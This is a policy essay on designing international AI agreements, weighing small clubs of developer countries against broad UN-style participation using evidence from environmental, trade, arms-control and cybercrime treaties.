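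Donors' influence has limits. Kenya had help from both UNEP and the American programme, but in 2012 its cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food, a policy the American trainers had not taught.

The same worry applies to AI. Okolo and Raji describe criticism of developing countries that adopt European rules written for other societies and much stronger regulators. A law requiring an expert audit of every high-risk system is worthless where no one can do the audit. Chinese and American training programmes also have commercial interests behind them, since officials who learn on one country's models may later buy them.

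The objection is a good reason to be careful about what a course covers. Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks is much the same in Beijing and in London. But each government should decide for itself how much risk to accept in return for cheaper health care, and a donor should leave that question out of the training. Governments can also protect themselves by using trainers from more than one country and by separating the drafting of laws from the teaching of methods.

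Governments that send officials on donor-funded courses could also ask that the officials practise on the donor's own products. Kenyan officials on a course in Beijing would evaluate a Chinese model and publish their findings, and those in London or San Francisco would do the same with an American one. If a donor refused, the governments would have reason to question the purpose of the course.

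## Whether wide participation makes agreements work

Training officials, paying for their travel and giving every government time to object make an agreement slower to reach and more expensive. The usual defence is that wide participation makes an agreement more legitimate, and that legitimate agreements work better. This is true only if fair talks produce a better text, people accept it, governments ratify and obey it, and the danger falls as a result. There is decent evidence for some of the early steps, but very little that the danger falls.

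### Fair talks and better texts

Albin and Druckman (2014), in *Procedures matter*, examined 22 bilateral and multilateral trade negotiations. They found a very strong correlation between how fair the procedure was and how effective the resulting agreement was. A fair division of the gains had a weaker link with effectiveness, and it helped only when the procedure had also been fair.

In ten large environmental negotiations, each with at least 20 parties, the correlation between fair procedure and effectiveness was about 0.8, and balanced representation mattered most. In ten smaller negotiations, many of them between two countries, fair procedure had no such benefit and by one measure did harm.

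In the environmental figures, "effective" refers to things like how many issues the negotiators settled, how quickly, and how many parties supported the result, not whether pollution fell. It is also uncertain whether fairer talks caused the better results, because an easy problem may make talks both fairer and more successful. The talks on climate change and the law of the sea, which were the largest, scored lowest on both fairness and effectiveness.

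The biosafety talks went better after Juan Mayr changed the format, which fits the pattern, but European opinion was shifting at the same time and may also explain the improvement.

### Does the public care who takes part?

People seem to slightly prefer inclusive institutions. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States to rate their confidence in the UN and the International Monetary Fund from 0 to 10. Some first read a sentence describing a good quality of the organisation, and others read nothing.

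A sentence about countries having an equal say raised confidence in the organisation by 0.26 points on average, the smallest of six effects. A sentence about the organisation's good influence on democracy within countries raised it by 0.53. When the researchers looked separately at security, the economy and climate change, equal say had no statistically significant effect in any of them. They reasonably point out that one sentence probably has less influence than years of hearing about an organisation, but the result still gives little support to the idea that an equal say alone is enough to win people's confidence.

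Two experiments have tested opinion about AI directly. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in mid-2024. Respondents chose between invented agreements with 40, 80, 120 or 160 member countries, which also differed in who had drafted them, how strictly they were enforced and what they covered. In the preliminary results, respondents preferred wide membership more strongly than any other feature. They also liked UN leadership and some form of enforcement. They may have wanted 160 members because they expected a bigger agreement to work better, not because they thought it was fairer.

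Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose rules that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than rules that did the reverse. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. It appeared in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and Britain, but not in the United States or China, which make most frontier AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

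Another American survey is a little more encouraging. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above", but multinational and public-private partnerships came ahead of the American government and private firms. By contrast, Li, in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. American support for an international body may well fall when people learn that Chinese officials will sit on it.

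### What makes governments ratify

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, used 211 global environmental treaties to test a common assumption among diplomats that a treaty cannot be both ambitious and widely joined. They counted each treaty's ratifications and adjusted for how long it had been open to join.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
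|---|---|
| Specific targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Help available to all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Treaties that help developing countries tend to be the big UN ones, which most governments would probably have joined anyway, so the 648% figure is not a reliable forecast of what a new fund would do. But funding plausibly does increase participation. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries.

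The results for monitoring and enforcement are less reassuring than they look. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they acknowledge that many may be nominal. Nominal provisions give governments no reason to stay out of a treaty. Spilker and Koubi, using data on 162 countries and 220 treaties, found that "hard" legal terms did deter ratification.

They also found fewer ratifications among countries whose legislatures had to approve a treaty by more than a simple majority. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which helps explain why it signed the biodiversity convention but never ratified it. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds vote.

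### Compliance with easy promises

Governments mostly keep the treaties they join, but this may mean very little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates why with an imagined school board member. Budget cuts have reduced rehearsals in her district, yet its orchestra makes as few mistakes as the one in a rival district that made no cuts. The extra rehearsals may be useless, or her district's orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose their treaties and seldom sign one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little change.

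A treaty's depth can be measured by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model that uses this measure, two countries agree to cut tariffs that start at 100%. Each could gain by cheating, but the other can respond by restoring its own high tariff for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the result strongly suggests that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

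Downs and colleagues disputed the view that governments mostly break treaties because the terms are unclear or because they lack the means to comply. Their explanation and the one they disputed could apply to different members of an AI agreement. A regulator in Malawi that misses a reporting deadline probably needs another member of staff, and punishing it would achieve nothing. A government that lets its leading company skip a safety test to stay ahead of a rival already has the staff. To comply, it needs to expect that it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

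### What 173 parties have achieved

The Cartagena Protocol talks became fairer, and most of the world's governments ratified the agreement. But by 2022, only about half of the parties had fully introduced the measures it requires. Nobody knows whether the Protocol has reduced harm to wild plants and animals, because there is no way to tell which genetically modified organisms would have spread without it.

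The Cartagena Protocol still affects the main exporters of modified crops, which haven't joined it, through the member countries they sell to. The United States, Argentina and Canada grew more than half of the world's modified crops in 2019, measured by area, and none of them is a party. A company in Iowa that wants to sell maize seed in Kenya still has to obey Kenyan law. The Protocol also requires its members' trade with non-members to be consistent with its aims. However, the exporting countries have no duty under the Protocol to make sure that their companies' notices are accurate.

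Countries that import AI would have less of this indirect power, because downloads are much harder to stop than seed shipments, and a developer that gives its model away may not care whether it has customers in Kenya.

### The trade ruling of 2006

Staying out of the Protocol helped the exporters in a trade dispute. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel mostly agreed with them in 2006, finding that the EU had delayed approvals without good reason and that six member states had banned crops without a proper risk assessment.

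The Europeans had asked the WTO panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account when it interpreted the trade rules. International law requires judges to consider other relevant rules that apply "between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every member of the WTO. Several members, including the three that had complained, had not joined the Protocol, so the panel decided it did not have to consider the Protocol.

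The exporters kept the Protocol, which had more than 130 parties, out of the case partly by not joining it. The panel left open whether it could have used the Protocol if every government in the dispute had joined. It did not strike the Protocol down or rule on whether modified crops were safe. In 2011 the WTO's appeal judges took a somewhat more flexible view of outside treaties in a case about Airbus.

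An AI treaty could face the same problem. If Ghana banned an American model under a treaty the United States had not joined, a WTO panel might ignore the treaty. Ghana would be better protected if a recognised standards body had adopted the safety test behind the ban, because WTO agreements generally favour measures based on international standards. The immediate danger is smaller than it was in 2006 because the WTO has had no working appeal court since 2019, so a government that loses a case can usually block the ruling by appealing. But this equally protects large countries that ignore rulings.

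### Ratifications without producers

Compliance with the Pandemic Agreement cannot be tested yet, because governments still have to finish its annex and 60 of them then have to ratify it. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, an agreement completed in May 2027 would take effect in early 2029.

The Pandemic Agreement can enter into force once 60 countries join, even if none of them has a vaccine manufacturer. The United States has left WHO and will probably not be among the first to join. American companies could still sign benefit-sharing contracts with WHO, but their government would not have committed to letting them export the vaccines.

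Other treaties cannot take effect until the important countries join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature.

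A similar rule for AI would give the United States a veto. It had about three-quarters of the AI supercomputing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so it could block any agreement that required members to have more than a quarter of the total. One solution is to apply the threshold only to duties that would put members' companies at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release. Warnings about attacks and help for regulators could begin with whichever countries join.

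### The argument for a small club

This is an argument for starting with the United States and China, which together had about nine-tenths of the computing performance in the same dataset. If those two governments agreed on safety tests and kept to them, the tests would cover nearly all frontier development, and including a third government would add little direct control. Adan, who favours inclusion, accepts that small groups reach agreement faster and that their rules can spread to others later.

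Speed is a serious advantage of negotiating in a small group. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, although they had already been arguing about a ban for years. They then opened the treaty to all countries, and about a hundred signed within months. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the treaty still stopped most atmospheric testing.

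Verification may also be easier in a small group. Inspectors would have to visit a limited number of large data centres, and companies will worry less about trade secrets if few governments see the results. But a treaty between two rivals could still need outsiders, because Li's surveys suggest that neither public would readily believe the other side's inspectors. Technicians from Singapore, Brazil or Kenya might be more acceptable to both.

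Non-nuclear countries also helped bring about the test ban by calling for one before the countries that drafted the treaty did. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, after fallout from an American bomb injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### How long could a club contain a capability?

A club is useful only if its members can keep a dangerous capability from spreading long enough to respond to it. The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long they have. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the best public closed models.

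So a club without China could expect only a few months between a closed model's public release and the point when anyone could download a similar one. The club might get more time by keeping the model private. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, would normally release it in April, and sees an open-weight rival match it in July. If the club holds back the release, it gets at least six months, from January to July. The rival may also take longer, because outside developers can't study or train on the answers of a model they can't use. Theft of the model would shorten the period.

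If China joined and stopped its companies from publishing such models, the delay could be considerably longer, because it would then depend on developers in countries such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have much less computing power. China's membership therefore matters more to containment than that of any number of countries without developers.

A few months is long enough to repair software. If a model can find weaknesses in the programs that run hospitals, the developer could warn the makers of those programs, who could send out corrected versions. But the hospital in Dhaka has to install the new version before the open-weight model arrives, and it gains nothing from the delay if its government has not heard about it. The club can create the delay by itself, but it needs other countries to get the repairs installed in that time.

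Talks on the pandemic annex have already lasted about 16 months, and an open-weight developer could probably match a new closed model in less time than that. Governments therefore do not have time to negotiate a new agreement for each danger. The members of an AI agreement would need to settle in advance who gets a warning and how soon.

### The argument for breadth

Companies might move to escape a club's rules. Moving is hard for a frontier developer today because it needs large data centres, scarce chips and staff willing to relocate. The United States can also stop it from taking the chips. The threat will grow as other countries build more data centres. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. A club would want the country to join before companies had a reason to move there.

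Misuse is a stronger reason for wide participation, because a criminal can use a copy of a model without training one, and can work from any country whose police will leave him alone. In its report, the World Internet Conference argues that no country or region can contain AI's dangers with its own rules, because data and models cross borders so easily. The organization wants the UN at the centre of a global system, as does the Chinese government, but the point about borders is valid regardless of who makes it.

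Another question is whether countries left out at the start will join later. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which collapsed in 1998, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which several governments signed from 2011 but which never took effect. She suggests that both suffered because they had excluded developing countries. That may have contributed, but the most visible damage came from within rich countries, when France walked out of the investment talks and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement.

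Her example of a club that did expand is a plan for a global minimum corporate tax, which began among rich countries and major economies and grew to include more than 130 countries. Yet African governments were unhappy enough with those talks to start new ones at the UN. A country may sign a club's rules because it has little choice and still look for a way to replace them.

Cybercrime treaties offer better evidence, and cybercrime is closer to AI misuse. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 helps police in different countries obtain electronic evidence from one another. It has about 80 parties, including Ghana and Nigeria, so a treaty written mainly by rich countries can attract other members. India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia promoted a rival treaty at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Human rights groups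 fear that governments will use the UN treaty against their critics. Leaving India out of the drafting in the 1990s probably saved time, but it has made investigators' work harder since.

Many of the governments that created the Global Dialogue on AI wanted a UN forum mainly for its legitimacy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*. Surveys suggest that including more countries raises public support only modestly. Inclusion may matter more to governments, if India's attitude to the Budapest Convention is typical.

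### Does a wider forum lose sight of catastrophe?

People who worry about losing control of AI can reasonably object that a forum of 190 governments may talk about skills, jobs and cheap computing power and never discuss the danger that made the agreement necessary. The themes of the New Delhi summit and the G77's statements both suggest this could happen.

Public opinion gives the objection some support. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India, and somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa than in Britain, Germany and the United States. But Indians, Brazilians and South Africans still put safety first. Across the survey, people with good educations, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Delegates mostly come from that group, so the public may care more about safety than summits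 suggest.

Small groups of rich countries did not stay focused on catastrophic risk either. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes within two years of the Bletchley summit, and developing countries had not outvoted either of them.

Countries in the Global South already face some severe risks. Viveros Álvarez argues in *The prerequisite for AI global governance* that weak infrastructure and past marginalisation leave many countries more exposed to AI's harms, including threats to their security. In February 2016, hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. American prosecutors later blamed North Korea. A similar group could now use AI agents to look for a way into a bank's systems. An agreement on AI risk that ignored such attacks would omit one of the most likely dangers.

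Her list also includes exploitative work and damage to the environment. These are real harms, but I would leave most of them to other agreements. Low pay for data workers in Nairobi is a matter for labour law and the companies that hire them. An agreement covering every harm AI can do would take years to negotiate, and the governments that host developers could use the delay as an excuse. A harm should qualify if it is severe and can cross borders. That would include an AI-assisted bank robbery in Dhaka as well as an AI system that nobody can switch off.

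Development can still have a place in the agreement, because countries may not join without it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a global framework for evaluating frontier models and, as a separate outcome, a framework for capacity and access. Giving each framework its own text and negotiators would stop talks on computing power from using up the time meant for safety tests. Governments should adopt both texts together, so that neither side gets the text it wants first and then loses interest in the other text.

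### Two staged designs

An agreement does not have to stay the size it was on its first day. Governments have used two main ways of combining a quick start with wide membership:

| | Core group with terms for joining | Universal framework with stricter protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The countries with the most control over the danger | Nearly everyone |
| First commitments | Demanding | Mostly reporting and cooperation |
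| How it grows | More countries join | Members accept further duties |
| Example | The 1963 test ban | The climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol |
| Main weakness | Latecomers get rules they did not write | The demanding duties may never come, or may cover too few countries |

Fewer countries joined the second stage of the climate treaties than the first. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, 170 countries had ratified the framework convention, which required little more than reporting, and 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets. That was a good result for a demanding treaty, since their model predicted only 64. The larger problem was that Kyoto's targets applied only to a fixed list of industrialised countries. China was not on the list, and by about 2006 it was emitting more carbon dioxide than the United States, which had never ratified.

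An AI protocol could avoid this by basing each country's duties on what its companies do. Any member with a company training a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power would take on the duties of a developer country. India would have few duties now and more if its companies began training such models. Members would need to revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

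Theory offers some support for starting with loose commitments. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models countries that contribute to a shared good such as a stable climate. In the model, a small coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partly, and broad, shallow agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones, even though they do not last as long. I doubt this carries over to the most dangerous AI models. Every tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting helps a little, whoever else takes part. But if 20 countries prevent the online release of a model that can design weapons, and one developer elsewhere publishes its equivalent, those countries have only delayed access to that capability.

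The Montreal Protocol combined parts of both designs and is probably the best one to copy. In 1985, governments agreed on a framework convention that required very little. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which set firm limits. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join even before there was a fund to help them. By 2009, every UN member had ratified it. AI would be harder to govern this way, because members could restrict trade in chips much more easily than trade in models.

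For AI, the framework could give every country warnings about serious incidents, a contact in each developer country and a say in how the rules develop. The United States, China and any other country with a frontier developer would negotiate the protocol on testing and release. A few countries chosen by the African Group and other regional blocs would attend. Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions have usually needed a crisis. If he is right, drafting the protocol before the crisis comes would help, even if the developer countries refuse to sign it today.

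The terms for joining an agreement need as much care as the duties it imposes. Existing members should not be able to demand extra concessions from each newcomer, as they can at the WTO, where China's entry took 15 years of bargaining. A single rival should not be able to keep a country out, either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls exports of nuclear technology, admits members by consensus. India applied in 2016 and is still waiting, largely because China objects. An AI club that wants India to join later should publish its conditions at the start and admit any country that meets them without a vote.
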